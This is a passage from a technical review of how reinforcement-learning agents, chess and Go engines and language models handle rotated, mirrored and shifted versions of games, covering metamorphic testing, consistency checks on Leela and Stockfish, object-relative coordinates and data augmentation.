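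2. The metamorphic relations turn each rule by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The example becomes "do not go east if there is a wall to the east", and so on for south and west.
3. The agent plays 250 games in which the program enforces the original rule and its three turned copies. If the average reward is significantly higher than without the rules, the experimenters count this as a weakness.

In the smallest Pac-Man level, some agents had learned not to walk into a wall to the north when there was no food there. Their reward rose when a program enforced the same rule in every direction, which suggests that they had learned a sensible rule for one direction but had not carried it over to the others. Walking into a wall is a mistake rather than a harmless preference, because each wasted step loses the agent a point.

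Between 8% and 16% of the rule sets revealed weaknesses, depending on the level. Randomly generated rules did so in 0 to 4% of cases, and blocking or forcing random moves did so in 0 to 2%. These random rates provide a baseline, because a few rule sets will pass the significance test by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. In the level with the lowest rate, 8% was twice the rate for random rules.

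Longer training didn't repair the faults. The agents averaged 785 points in the full-sized level without capsules (the items that let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while). Doubling their training raised the average to 796, while enforcing a selection of the useful rules raised it to 1,195. This fits the earlier argument that more practice on the same levels need not teach an agent the symmetry. But each rule set also includes the rule in its original direction, which the agent may have followed only nine times in ten, so part of the gain may come from making the agent more consistent in the direction it had already learned.

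The experiment applied rotated rules to situations that came up in ordinary play, without rotating the levels, and its agents did not take images as input. The missing symmetry was therefore already lowering their scores in the levels they had trained on. The method also depends on using a relation that fits the task. In five simulated driving tasks, the relations exchanged left and right lane changes and treated all nearby vehicles alike. In three of these tasks, random rules exposed more weaknesses than rules transformed by the relations. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not describe those tasks well, or that the policies had faults of another kind.

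Tappler and colleagues call their method the first metamorphic testing of reinforcement learning agents, but similar tests already existed. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes earlier work that tested policies with hand-designed "relaxations", and *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a conference paper on the same idea. A relaxation makes a task easier, so a policy that solves the original should also solve the relaxed version. HackAtari's simplified games use the same reasoning. Tappler and colleagues add a relation between directions, which is the kind needed to test an agent on a rotated level.

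### Checking a symmetry from recorded play

All these relations assume that the game really has the symmetry. A tester who has a copy of the game can check this by playing matching moves, as in the first step above. Recorded play may be enough if the tester has no copy.

Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021), in *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, start from a symmetry that an expert suspects and measure how well the records support it. In their example of a cart with a pole, the state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The suspected symmetry reverses the signs of all four numbers and swaps left and right pushes. If pushing right in state s leads to s′, then pushing left in −s should lead to −s′.

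For a game with separate states, such as a grid of tiles, the method has four steps:

1. From the recorded moves, estimate how likely each next state is after each state and action.
2. Transform every recorded move (s, a, s′) into its supposed counterpart (gs, ga, gs′).
3. Calculate the share of counterparts that the records confirm, meaning that ga in gs always led to gs′.
4. Accept the symmetry if this share exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

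Positions on a continuous track almost never repeat exactly, so the third step is different for the cart. A neural network learns how densely the recorded moves cover each region of possible moves. The program then sets a cut-off from the recorded moves, for example the density that 90% of them exceed, and counts how many transformed moves also exceed it.

The method treats missing evidence as evidence against the symmetry. In Simple Zelda's training levels the key was always on the left, so recorded play would contain no levels with the key on the right. Hardly any mirrored move would have a match, and the method would reject a symmetry that holds. A tester can avoid this by checking only counterparts whose starting state and action occur in the records. Suppose there are 200 recorded moves, the records contain the starting state and action for 150 of their counterparts, and the next state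 is the expected one in 147 of those. The method's share is 147/200, or 73.5%, but 98% of the 150 counterparts that could be checked agreed. The three disagreements are worth examining, because Chang and colleagues showed that a symmetry that fails at a single obstacle can distort the values of many other states.

Angelotti and colleagues' method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it would need some changes to work for games with randomly moving enemies. It checks only how actions change the game's state, so a tester has to compare the recorded rewards as well. If the key on the left were worth a point and the key on the right nothing, every move could pass the test, even though an agent that ignored the right-hand key would be playing correctly.

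## Do strong board-game programs judge rotated and mirrored boards alike?

The agents described so far choose each move directly from what they observe. The best chess and Go programs also search through possible continuations before choosing a move. They play far better than any human, but they still have some of the same weakness. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess program, usually gives a board and its rotated copy nearly the same evaluation, but in rare cases the evaluations differ greatly.

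### When two chess positions are equivalent

Pawns are the main obstacle to rotating a chess position. White pawns always move up the board, so a white pawn on the second row is six squares from the far edge, where it can become a queen. A half turn of the board puts that pawn on the seventh row, one square from the edge. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, is the other obstacle, because mirroring the board from left to right puts the king on a square from which it can't castle.

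In chess, left–right mirroring is a symmetry once neither player can castle, even with pawns on the board. The rotations and the other reflections are symmetries only when neither player can castle and no pawns remain.

Swapping the two players' sides is a different operation, and it works in any position. It flips the board from top to bottom, changes the colour of every piece, gives the move to the other player and swaps the players' castling rights. A white pawn on the second row becomes a black pawn on the seventh, also six squares from promotion. The position's value should stay the same if the program reports it for the player to move, as Leela does, and change sign if the program reports it from White's side.

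A network can learn to treat a position and its color-swapped copy alike with little extra training if its input is arranged well. In AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues trained on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, the network receives the board from the current player's side, with one set of grids marking that player's pieces and another marking the opponent's. If the program flips Black's view from top to bottom, a position and its color-swapped copy produce nearly the same input. This arrangement does not help with a rotated board.

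### Leela on 200,000 boards

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, generated 200,000 chess positions without pawns or castling. Each had eight pieces, the same four for White and for Black, on random squares. They then applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference between Leela's evaluations.

Leela's evaluation predicts the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. Leela searched 400 nodes per evaluation, where a node is one position in the tree of continuations. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions, by more than 0.25 for 0.6% (about 1,200 positions) and by more than 0.5 for 0.09% (about 180 positions).

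To see how large these differences are, we can convert them into winning chances. If q is the evaluation and d is the probability of a draw, then

probability of winning = (q + 1 − d) / 2

So if d stays the same, changing the evaluation by 0.5 changes the chance of winning by 25 percentage points. In Fluri and colleagues' most striking examples, rotating a board or swapping the sides changed Leela's estimate of the chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points, so at least one of the two estimates must have been badly wrong.

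The 20.2% figure counts a position if any of its versions differs enough, so a single random rotation would exceed the threshold less often. The experimenters compared evaluations without playing the positions out, so the results don't show how many games a program would lose because of such errors. A difference of 0.05 would rarely matter, but one of 0.5 easily could.

Leela handled swapped sides much better. On 400,000 middle-game positions from master games, its evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. Those positions came from real games and each had only one transformed copy, so this result isn't directly comparable with the one for rotation. But Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, did worse on the same swapped positions than on the rotated and mirrored ones, with differences above 0.05 in 25.0% and 7.5% of cases respectively. The real positions were therefore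 not easier for every program. Leela's good result is more likely due to an input arranged like AlphaZero's.

Learning the rotations would also have helped Leela little in training, because pawnless positions are rare in play and treating up and down alike would be a mistake when there are pawns on the board.

### How much does search help?

Search adds a lot of playing strength. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated their Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search. The network alone, always playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, the rating was 5,185. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

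More search also makes evaluations more consistent. Fluri and colleagues tested this most thoroughly with a check that involves no rotation. Leela's evaluation should hardly change after it plays the move it considers best. Searching eight times as many nodes (3,200 instead of 400) reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a change counted as a failure.

There are fewer results for rotated and mirrored boards. The table gives the share of pawnless positions whose evaluations differed by more than each threshold. It covers two ways Stockfish can evaluate a position, a neural network and a formula designed by human experts.

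| Program | Nodes searched | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 400 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela | 1,600 | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Stockfish, network | 81,000 | 7.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Stockfish, formula | 81,000 | 25.9% | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| Stockfish, formula | 4.1 million | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The figures for Leela and Stockfish are not directly comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win much sooner than Leela does, which inflates Stockfish's differences. More search reduced failures in both programs. Stockfish's formula failed 7 to 17 times less often with about 50 times as many nodes. Leela's failures fell by less than half with four times as many nodes. In the best-move check, the same increase roughly halved the small failures and cut those above 0.25 to about a third.

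Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the network's evaluations over many positions that could follow. Silver and colleagues point out that this averaging tends to cancel out the network's errors. Errors that depend on orientation may cancel less well, because rotating the starting position also rotates every position that the search reaches from it. For example, if the network overrates kings in the upper half of the board, it will do so throughout the tree. This could explain why extra search helped Leela so little with rotated boards, although none of these studies tested this.

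Stockfish's search can cause it to score a position and its mirror image differently. It skips a continuation once it has found a better alternative, so the order in which it tries moves affects what it skips. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, found that mirroring a position changes this order. When they modified the program to try corresponding moves in the same order, 95.4% of the differences on random positions disappeared, along with 68% of those on positions from real games. These searches looked ahead ten moves, counting each player's move separately. At 20 moves, matching the order completely removed only about 10% of the differences on random positions and 5% on real ones, though it reduced about half to less than 0.4 pawns.

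Martin and colleagues consider this a feature of the program, not a bug, because the first order has to be arbitrary and making it symmetric would slow the program down without making it stronger. They let Stockfish analyse 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes and always found a search depth beyond which the differences stayed within their tolerance. A chess player who runs long analyses can therefore reasonably ignore most of these differences, but at a given depth the evaluation can still depend on the board's orientation.

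### Random pieces and real games

Rotation tests need boards without pawns, and placing pieces at random can create positions that rarely occur in games. A high failure rate on such boards may be weak evidence of how a program performs in ordinary play.

Direct evidence shows that random positions exaggerate the problem for Stockfish. In tests by Martin and colleagues at a depth of 20 moves, Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one version of a position but not the other for more than 3% of random positions, compared with 0.4% of positions from games on the website Lichess. After left–right mirroring, its evaluations differed by more than the tolerance for 3.4% of 21,000 Lichess positions, averaged over a range of tolerances. On an older set that included random positions and chess problems, doubling the depth from 10 to 20 made little difference.

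The same may be true of Leela, but it uses a different kind of search, so its results can't simply be scaled down by Stockfish's ratio. Left–right mirroring would allow a more realistic test because it works with pawns on the board, once castling is no longer possible.

Random sampling also misses some of the worst cases, so Fluri and colleagues searched for them with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random boards and keeps those whose evaluation changes most after a half turn. It then swaps pieces between pairs of boards, makes small random changes and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the first run examined 50,000 boards and found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of them, compared with 0.01% for random sampling, or roughly 45 boards instead of 5. But a smaller share of its boards had differences above 0.05 (8.9%, compared with 15.0%).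 The algorithm concentrates on the most severe failures, so its results do not estimate how often failures occur in play.

All the Leela results come from one network, labelled T807785, and another network could have different blind spots.

### Eight versions of every Go position

Go is much better suited to using these symmetries. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. The rules depend only on which points are next to each other, so all eight rotations and reflections of the board are symmetries.

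A move in Go is either a point on the board or a pass, so the network outputs 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. Rotating the board moves the 361 point probabilities in the same way as the stones and leaves the pass probability in place.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human games. For each position s, its search produced a list of move probabilities π, and the finished game gave a result z, which was 1 if the current player won and −1 if that player lost. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, training adjusted the network to reduce

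(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the result the network predicts and p(a) is the probability it gives to move a. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third, scaled by c, keeps the network's weights θ small.

Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries in two ways. In training, it turned each position into eight examples, so (s, π, z) also appeared as (gs, gπ, z) for every rotation and reflection g. The value target z stayed the same while the policy target π was transformed with the board, as an invariant value and an equivariant policy require. The network therefore practised each corner sequence in all four corners.

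The second use was in the search, where the program applied a random rotation or reflection to each position before the network evaluated it. Suppose the network rates a position at 0.6 in its usual orientation but averages 0.4 over all eight versions. A search that never transforms the board always gets 0.6. With random transformations, the expected rating is 0.4. The search evaluates each position only once, so the averaging happens across the many positions in the tree.

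This makes the search even-handed even if the network isn't. Rotating the whole board first makes no difference to the expected rating, because a random choice among the eight versions is the same random choice whichever version we start from:

(1/8) Σ v(hgs) = (1/8) Σ v(hs)

Both sums run over all eight transformations h. Applying g and then each h gives the same eight transformations in a different order, so both sums contain the same eight numbers. Individual searches can still differ by chance.

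### Why AlphaZero gave the symmetries up

AlphaZero did not train on rotated or mirrored positions or transform boards during its search, even in Go, whose rules are symmetric. Silver and colleagues wanted one method for Go, chess and shogi, and the rules of chess and shogi are asymmetric. A new game may not have these symmetries either.

AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, winning 60 of 100 games of Go. The 95% interval for that win rate is about 50% to 70%, so the match is good evidence that a program can reach this level without using the board's symmetries, but weaker evidence that AlphaZero was the better player.

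AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, while the three-day AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million. The extra games may have made up for the lack of rotated and mirrored copies in AlphaZero's training data. The programs also differed in other ways, such as which version of the network generated the practice games, so AlphaZero's win doesn't show that the symmetries were useless. The match also measured playing strength, not whether AlphaZero would have given the eight versions of a Go board the same value.

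### Language models reading a chess board

Language models learn mainly from text, not by playing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them to evaluate chess positions written in a standard notation. The notation lists the board row by row from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, R2k4 means a white rook, two empty squares, the black king and four empty squares. Its mirror image is 4k2R. A half turn also reverses the order of the rows, so the whole board description is written backwards.

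The researchers used 500 pairs of positions for each test and counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns (three pawns, or roughly the value of a knight or bishop). For swapped sides, they reversed the sign of one evaluation before comparing. Refusals, failed requests and false announcements of checkmate counted against a model. The table gives the share of consistent pairs.

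| Model | Half turn | Left–right mirror | Sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% |

Leela's evaluations of rotated and mirrored boards stayed within 0.25 of each other for 99.4% of positions, while no language model was consistent on more than about one rotated pair in nine. The two tests used different scales and positions, so the percentages can't be compared exactly, but the gap is large.

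Many of the failures began with misreading the board. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, usually on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 of these answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every rotated position had exactly one king of each colour. The models declined only 355 times when given the same positions before rotation. Hu, Cao and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the usual form of the notation, in which Black's home rows come first. Leela and AlphaZero receive the board as a grid, so they don't have to reconstruct it from a line of text.

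Changing the wording alone reduced consistency much less in most models. When the researchers described an unrotated position in words instead of notation, GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of pairs. The test positions may still account for part of the failure on rotation. The researchers generated them through random play and then removed the pawns, and in 223 of the 500 pairs the original allowed castling while the rotated copy did not. They kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated within 80 centipawns of each other, which limits the error from castling but doesn't make those pairs exactly equivalent.

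The models gave these answers in late November 2025. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at length before answering, and it did no better on rotation than the others. It differs from them in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of reasoning, which would require testing the same model with and without lengthy reasoning.

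## Does a view centred on the player's character help?

Most video games, unlike chess and Go, have a player's character, so an agent can view the level relative to that character. Such an agent can't tie its actions to places on the screen, so shifting or turning the whole level need not affect it, although mirroring still does.

### What the subtraction cancels

Derstroff and colleagues call their version ORCA, short for Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor. The agent receives a list of objects instead of a picture. A program measures every object from a reference object, the anchor, which is usually the player's character. For an object of type c at position p with velocity v, the agent receives

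[c, R(p − p₀), R(v − v₀)]

where p₀ and v₀ are the anchor's position and velocity, and R is the rotation that undoes the anchor's heading. If the anchor faces at an angle φ, measured anticlockwise from "right", the two numbers for the position are

distance ahead = (x − x₀) cos φ + (y − y₀) sin φ

distance to the left = −(x − x₀) sin φ + (y − y₀) cos φ

Suppose the whole level shifts by b. Both positions change by b, so their difference stays the same:

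(p + b) − (p₀ + b) = p − p₀

If the whole level rotates by G instead, the positions become Gp and Gp₀. The anchor turns too, so the rotation that undoes its heading becomes RGᵀ, where Gᵀ is the reverse of G. The two turns cancel:

RGᵀ(Gp − Gp₀) = RGᵀG(p − p₀) = R(p − p₀)

Velocities work the same way. The agent therefore receives the same input before and after the change, so any policy, even an untrained one, gives each action the same probability as before.

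For example, on a board whose coordinates run from 0 to 10, the character stands at (2, 1) facing up, and a key lies at (5, 3).

| Level | Character | Facing | Key | Key minus character | After undoing the heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | up | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | 2 ahead, 3 to the right |
| Shifted by (4, 1) | (6, 2) | up | (9, 4) | (3, 2) | 2 ahead, 3 to the right |
| Turned 90° clockwise | (1, 8) | right | (3, 5) | (2, −3) | 2 ahead, 3 to the right |
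| Mirrored | (8, 1) | up | (5, 3) | (−3, 2) | 2 ahead, 3 to the left |

Subtracting the character's position corrects for a shift, but a rotated level also needs the rotation R. In a mirrored level, the key is on the character's other side. No combination of shifts and rotations can undo the mirroring, because every rotation matrix has determinant 1 and a mirroring has determinant −1. A program could remove the difference between left and right from the input, but then the agent wouldn't know which way to turn.

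The guarantee covers only changes that move everything together. If one platform moves and the rest of the level doesn't, their relative positions change and the agent faces a new situation.

### Thirteen Atari games and a shifted screen

Derstroff and colleagues trained five kinds of agent on 13 Atari games, with 40 million frames and five runs for each. One kind learned from pixels, and the other four learned from a list of objects that a program read from the game's memory. Each of these four combined either a plain network or a transformer with coordinates that were either absolute (measured from the corner of the screen) or relative to the player. The transformer with relative coordinates is called ORBiT.

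In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches a human player. Losses are shares of retained performance, and all figures are interquartile means.

| Agent | Score in the normal games | Loss after a shift | Loss on HackAtari variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Plain network, absolute | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Plain network, relative | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
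| Transformer, absolute | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative (ORBiT) | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |

To shift the game on the screen without cutting any of it off, the experimenters trimmed a random part of the picture's empty border. For the agents with object lists, the experimenters added the same offset to every coordinate. They left out three of the 13 games because those games fill the whole frame. A shift doesn't change which button is correct, so the agents didn't have to relabel any buttons.

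The results for relative coordinates were predictable, since the subtraction cancels the offset. The losses of 1% and 5% are chance variation between games, and the test only confirms that the program implements the formula correctly. The other three rows are more informative. In Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21, the pixel agents fell from 17 to −19 and the plain network with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −9. The damage varied a lot between games, and in Space Invaders the same plain network scored 367 before the shift and 355 after it.

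The pixel agents probably did worst because of the flattened layer that follows the convolutions, though the convolutions themselves handle shifts well.

Relative coordinates also helped in the unaltered games, but unevenly. The pixel agents had a higher average score than ORBiT in eight of the 13 games. ORBiT's largest advantage was in Asterix, where the player moves between horizontal lanes to collect some objects and avoid others. It averaged 213,542 points there, compared with 10,848 for the same transformer with absolute coordinates and 2,800 for the pixel agents. A cauldron just to the right of the player calls for the same move in every lane, so an agent with relative coordinates has to learn that move only once. However, ORBiT's scores varied widely across its five runs, with a standard deviation of about 126,000.

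Changing the coordinates did not stop the plain network from depending on the order of the objects in the list. When the experimenters shuffled the objects, it lost 85% to 93% of its performance with either kind of coordinates. It has separate weights for each place in the list, much as a flattened layer has for each place on the screen. The transformers treat the list as an unordered set, and shuffling did not affect them.

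### Why the pixel agents lost only 7% on HackAtari

The pixel agents lost little on the HackAtari variations that Derstroff and colleagues used, whereas Blüml and colleagues found large drops. Most of the difference comes from the choice of variations. Blüml and colleagues used about 30 variations of 17 games, and some of the worst failures followed changes of colour or the removal of dangers. With a red paddle and ball in Breakout, pixel agents trained with the same algorithm, PPO, fell from 391 points to 4. In Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, they fell from 13,525 to 0. Derstroff and colleagues used ten variations, which included neither of these.

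The two studies share four variations. The scores below are for PPO agents that learned from pixels. Blüml and colleagues report interquartile means, while Derstroff and colleagues report plain averages.

| Variation | Blüml and colleagues | Derstroff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar, all enemies are pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 578 → 591 |
| Boxing, positions switched | 99 → 57 | 92 → 91 |
| Frostbite, ice floes moved | 301 → 9 | 285 → 46 |
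| Ms Pacman, another maze | 7,225 → 326 | 3,907 → 466 |

The studies agree that performance does not drop in Amidar but collapses in Frostbite and Ms Pacman. They disagree about the fourth game, Boxing. Blüml and colleagues trained their agents for five times as many frames, but nobody has tested whether that explains the difference.

In Pong, the pixel agents may not have faced a variation. According to HackAtari's documentation, the "hidden enemy" option removes the opponent from the list of objects, which does not change the picture. If so, the pixel agents' unchanged score of 17 is not evidence of robustness, and it does not conflict with the 2024 study in which pixel agents failed when the opponent disappeared from the screen.

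The agents with object lists did lose track of the opponent. The scores of both networks collapsed with absolute coordinates but held up with relative ones. This result doesn't follow from the algebra, because removing an object is not a shift, and Derstroff and colleagues don't explain it.

The two studies also measure losses differently. Retained performance counts from the lowest possible score, whereas Blüml and colleagues subtract what a random player earns in each version:

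change = [(M_var − R_var) − (M_org − R_org)] / |M_org − R_org|

M is the agent's score and R is the random player's score, each measured in both the variation and the original game. In Boxing, the agent's score falls from 99 in the original to 57 in the variation, while a random player scores 1.5 and 1.1. By this formula the change is (55.9 − 97.5) / 97.5, a loss of 43%. Retained performance measures scores from −100, which gives 157/199, a loss of 21%.

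Milder variations, a more lenient measure and an average that drops the worst results therefore explain the 7% better than sturdier agents would.

Comparisons between agents within the study are more reliable because all the agents faced the same variations, except in Pong. When the floes moved in Frostbite, ORBiT's score fell from 261 to 215, while the pixel agents' score fell from 285 to 46. In the other Ms Pacman maze, ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214. The guarantee doesn't apply there because the maze is not a shifted copy of the old one.

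### Rotation and the game of Tag

None of this is evidence about rotation, because the Atari characters have no heading that the program could use. R therefore has no effect, and the formula reduces to subtraction. Derstroff and colleagues make the same point about their own Atari results. For rotation, they rely on the proof and on Tag, a small game of their own.

In Tag, the player chases a moving target around a square arena. Five distractors move like the target and differ from it only in type, and two landmarks stay still. All of these objects have a heading. The player controls its speed and steering. It scores a catch whenever it gets close enough to the target, and the target and distractors then reappear elsewhere. The table shows the number of catches in 500 steps, after three million steps of training, for different reference objects.

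| Reference object | Transformer | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| A distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| A landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The proof holds for every reference object in the table, so agents that measured everything from a landmark had the same protection against shifts and rotations as those that measured from the player. The landmark agents still played about as badly as agents with absolute coordinates. A landmark never moves, so measuring from it subtracts the same constant from every object's position. The network still has to work out where the target is relative to the player and which way the player is facing, both of which are already in the input when the player is the reference object.

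Invariance alone therefore doesn't make a good player. Much of the benefit in Tag came from giving the network the one relation that the task depends on, so someone has to know which relation that is. Derstroff and colleagues chose the reference objects by hand. They did not test having a program list the relation between every pair of objects instead, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 with ten objects to 780 with 40.

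They also did not test a trained agent in a turned arena, but the proof covers that case. After a quarter turn the arena is still the same square, and "steer left" means left of the player's heading, so neither the input nor the correct action changes. In a mirrored arena the agent would have to steer the other way. It would probably manage because of its training levels rather than the view, since the target appears on either side of the player at random and the agent has practised both.

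The reference object can be something other than a character. In a simulation of table football, where each side controls eleven figures, Derstroff and colleagues measured everything from the ball. In a match that ran until the two sides had scored 50,000 goals in total, ORBiT conceded 73 to the same transformer with absolute coordinates. In a second match of the same length, it conceded 330 to a plain network that received the position of the ball and the positions and speeds of the rods. These matches show how well the agents learned the game on a table that was never shifted or rotated.

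### Following instructions with a centred picture

Object lists make the subtraction easy, but the same idea works with pictures. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, compared a fixed view of a nine-by-nine-square room with a view centred on the agent. The agent received written instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". In training, it learned to pick up ten kinds of object but to put only three of them on the bed. The test was to put the other seven there.

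| View | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole room, fixed | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Five by five squares, centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Similar task in a 3D room, seen from the agent's position | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The difference between 0.40 and 0.60 only just passes the usual test of significance, with five runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.14 in both grid versions. A control experiment gave stronger evidence. The small window had both kept the agent in the middle and hidden part of the room, so Hill and colleagues trained agents with a centred window large enough to show the whole room at all times. These agents reached 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Keeping the agent in a constant place in the picture therefore accounts for the improvement, and hiding part of the room was unnecessary.

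Another possible explanation was that an agent with a fixed view might lose track of its own position while carrying an object, because the object covers it. Making the agent visible behind the object did not help. Accuracy was 0.38, compared with 0.42 when the agent was hidden.

Cropping mattered more in the Zelda mazes of Ye and colleagues than in Hill and colleagues' experiments. In the mazes, centring the view without cropping it left the win rate at about 1%. A plausible reason for the difference is that Hill and colleagues tested their agents in the same bare room where the agents had trained, so the full view contained no unfamiliar walls. They tested new combinations of objects and instructions, not shifted, turned or mirrored levels. Their results suggest that a centred view helps an agent reuse a skill, which is a broader but less certain benefit than the one derived from the algebra.

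### What the view costs

Subtracting the character's position discards information about where the character is. If the list of objects leaves out the walls, an agent in a corner may receive the same input as one in the middle of the room. Fixed objects can make up for this by serving as landmarks. The loss hardly mattered in Tag, since ORBiT still made 21.9 catches when the experimenters removed both landmarks for the test. The results in Pong are less clear. The transformer scored 13 with relative coordinates and 18 with absolute ones, and Derstroff and colleagues suspect that the game is harder without absolute positions. But the plain network scored 18 with both, which is evidence against a general problem.

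Some judgements are easier from a fixed view. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a grid world with two simulated monkeys, in which the agent should take food only if the dominant monkey can't see it. They first trained networks to judge whether the dominant monkey could see the food. With a fixed view, the networks passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while with a view centred on the agent they reached only about 83% after 20. The answer depends on where the food is relative to the dominant monkey, not on the agent's own position. A network with a centred view can work out that relation by subtracting one relative position from another, but it has to learn to do so, much like the Tag agents that measured from a landmark.

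When the agents also had to walk to the food, the centred view worked better, but only if their actions were also relative to their heading. Agents that moved forward, backward, left or right took the food in 93% of the cases where they should and left it alone in 99% of the cases where they shouldn't. Agents with the same view that moved north, south, east or west failed to learn the task. The view didn't show them which way they were facing and, unlike in Ye and colleagues' work, no code rotated their actions to match the view.

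In games where the character has no heading, a program can centre the view on the character but has no heading to align it with. In the example above, the agent would receive (3, 2) in the original level and (2, −3) in the turned one, and would have to learn each orientation separately. Labash and colleagues gave their agents a heading by making them face the way they had last moved. That could work in other games, as long as the starting direction turns with the level.

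A view centred on the character also requires the program to find the character. Derstroff and colleagues read its position from the game's memory and assumed that this position was always available and correct. If a detector misplaced the character by three pixels, the relative position of every other object would be wrong by three pixels, whereas with absolute coordinates only the character's own entry would be wrong. If the detector missed the character altogether, the program could not calculate any relative positions.

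A centred picture also has to be larger than the level. To show a whole level of w by h tiles wherever the character stands, it needs (2w − 1) × (2h − 1) tiles. For a room of 13 by 9 tiles, that is 425 tiles instead of 117, and most of the extra ones are empty margin. Hill and colleagues had to lower the resolution from nine by nine to seven by seven pixels per square to fit their large window into memory. Cropping keeps the picture small but hides distant objects, and with the small window their agents took longer to learn and did slightly worse in training.

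People don't necessarily like centred views. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied how people judge the artificial agents they play with in a coin-collecting game. They gave the agents a centred view because earlier work had found that it helps agents generalise. But human players in pilot tests said the way the picture changed confused them, so the main study showed people the whole room from a fixed view. McKee and colleagues did not measure how much the centred view affected people's play. Derstroff and colleagues motivate relative coordinates by pointing out that people naturally take the player's perspective in video games. This is compatible with the pilot players' confusion, since a person can look at a fixed picture and still think "the coin is to my left".

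## Can flipped and rotated training data teach the symmetry?

A view centred on the character doesn't solve mirroring, but an agent could practise on mirrored pictures, which are very easy to make. Image recognition has long used this kind of data augmentation. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* that random flips and crops enlarged the training set of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, by a factor of 2,048.

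### A cat survives a flip, but "left" does not

Flipping a game picture can make its recorded action wrong. If the picture shows a key on the left and the recorded action is "left", the flip puts the key on the right, but the recorded action is still "left". A photograph labelled "cat" doesn't have this problem, because its mirror image still shows a cat.

Suppose the best action is left in a state s and right in its mirror image gs. A policy that has to treat both pictures alike chooses left with some probability p and right with some probability q in both. It is correct with probability p in s and q in gs, so on average it is correct with probability

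(p + q) / 2 ≤ 1/2

because p and q can't add up to more than 1. A policy that always goes left is right every time in s and wrong every time in gs.

The harm from the wrong labels depends on the training levels. If keys appear on both sides, the flipped pictures conflict with what the agent experiences in play. If keys appear only on the left, there is no such conflict, and the agent learns the wrong move for the mirrored level.

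The five-cell game from earlier shows the second case. After one game with the key in cell 1, we add a flipped copy with the key in cell 5. If we keep the action "left" in the copy, each active weight rises by 1 − p, where p is the current probability of going left. If we change the action to "right", each active weight falls by p.

| Training so far | w₁ | w₃ (character) | w₅ | Goes left, key in cell 1 | Goes left, key in cell 5 |
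|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game, key in cell 1 | 0.575 | 0.475 | −0.100 | 74% | 59% |
| Plus a flipped copy with "left" | 0.575 | 0.882 | 0.307 | 81% | 77% |
| Plus a flipped copy with "right" | 0.575 | −0.118 | −0.693 | 61% | 31% |

Adding the copy with the wrong action leaves the agent worse prepared for the mirrored level than adding no copy. Adding the copy with the right action provides the first training signal for the weight on cell 5. It also moves the weight on the character's own cell back towards zero, which weakens the agent's habit of always going left.

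### RAD: altered pictures, unaltered actions

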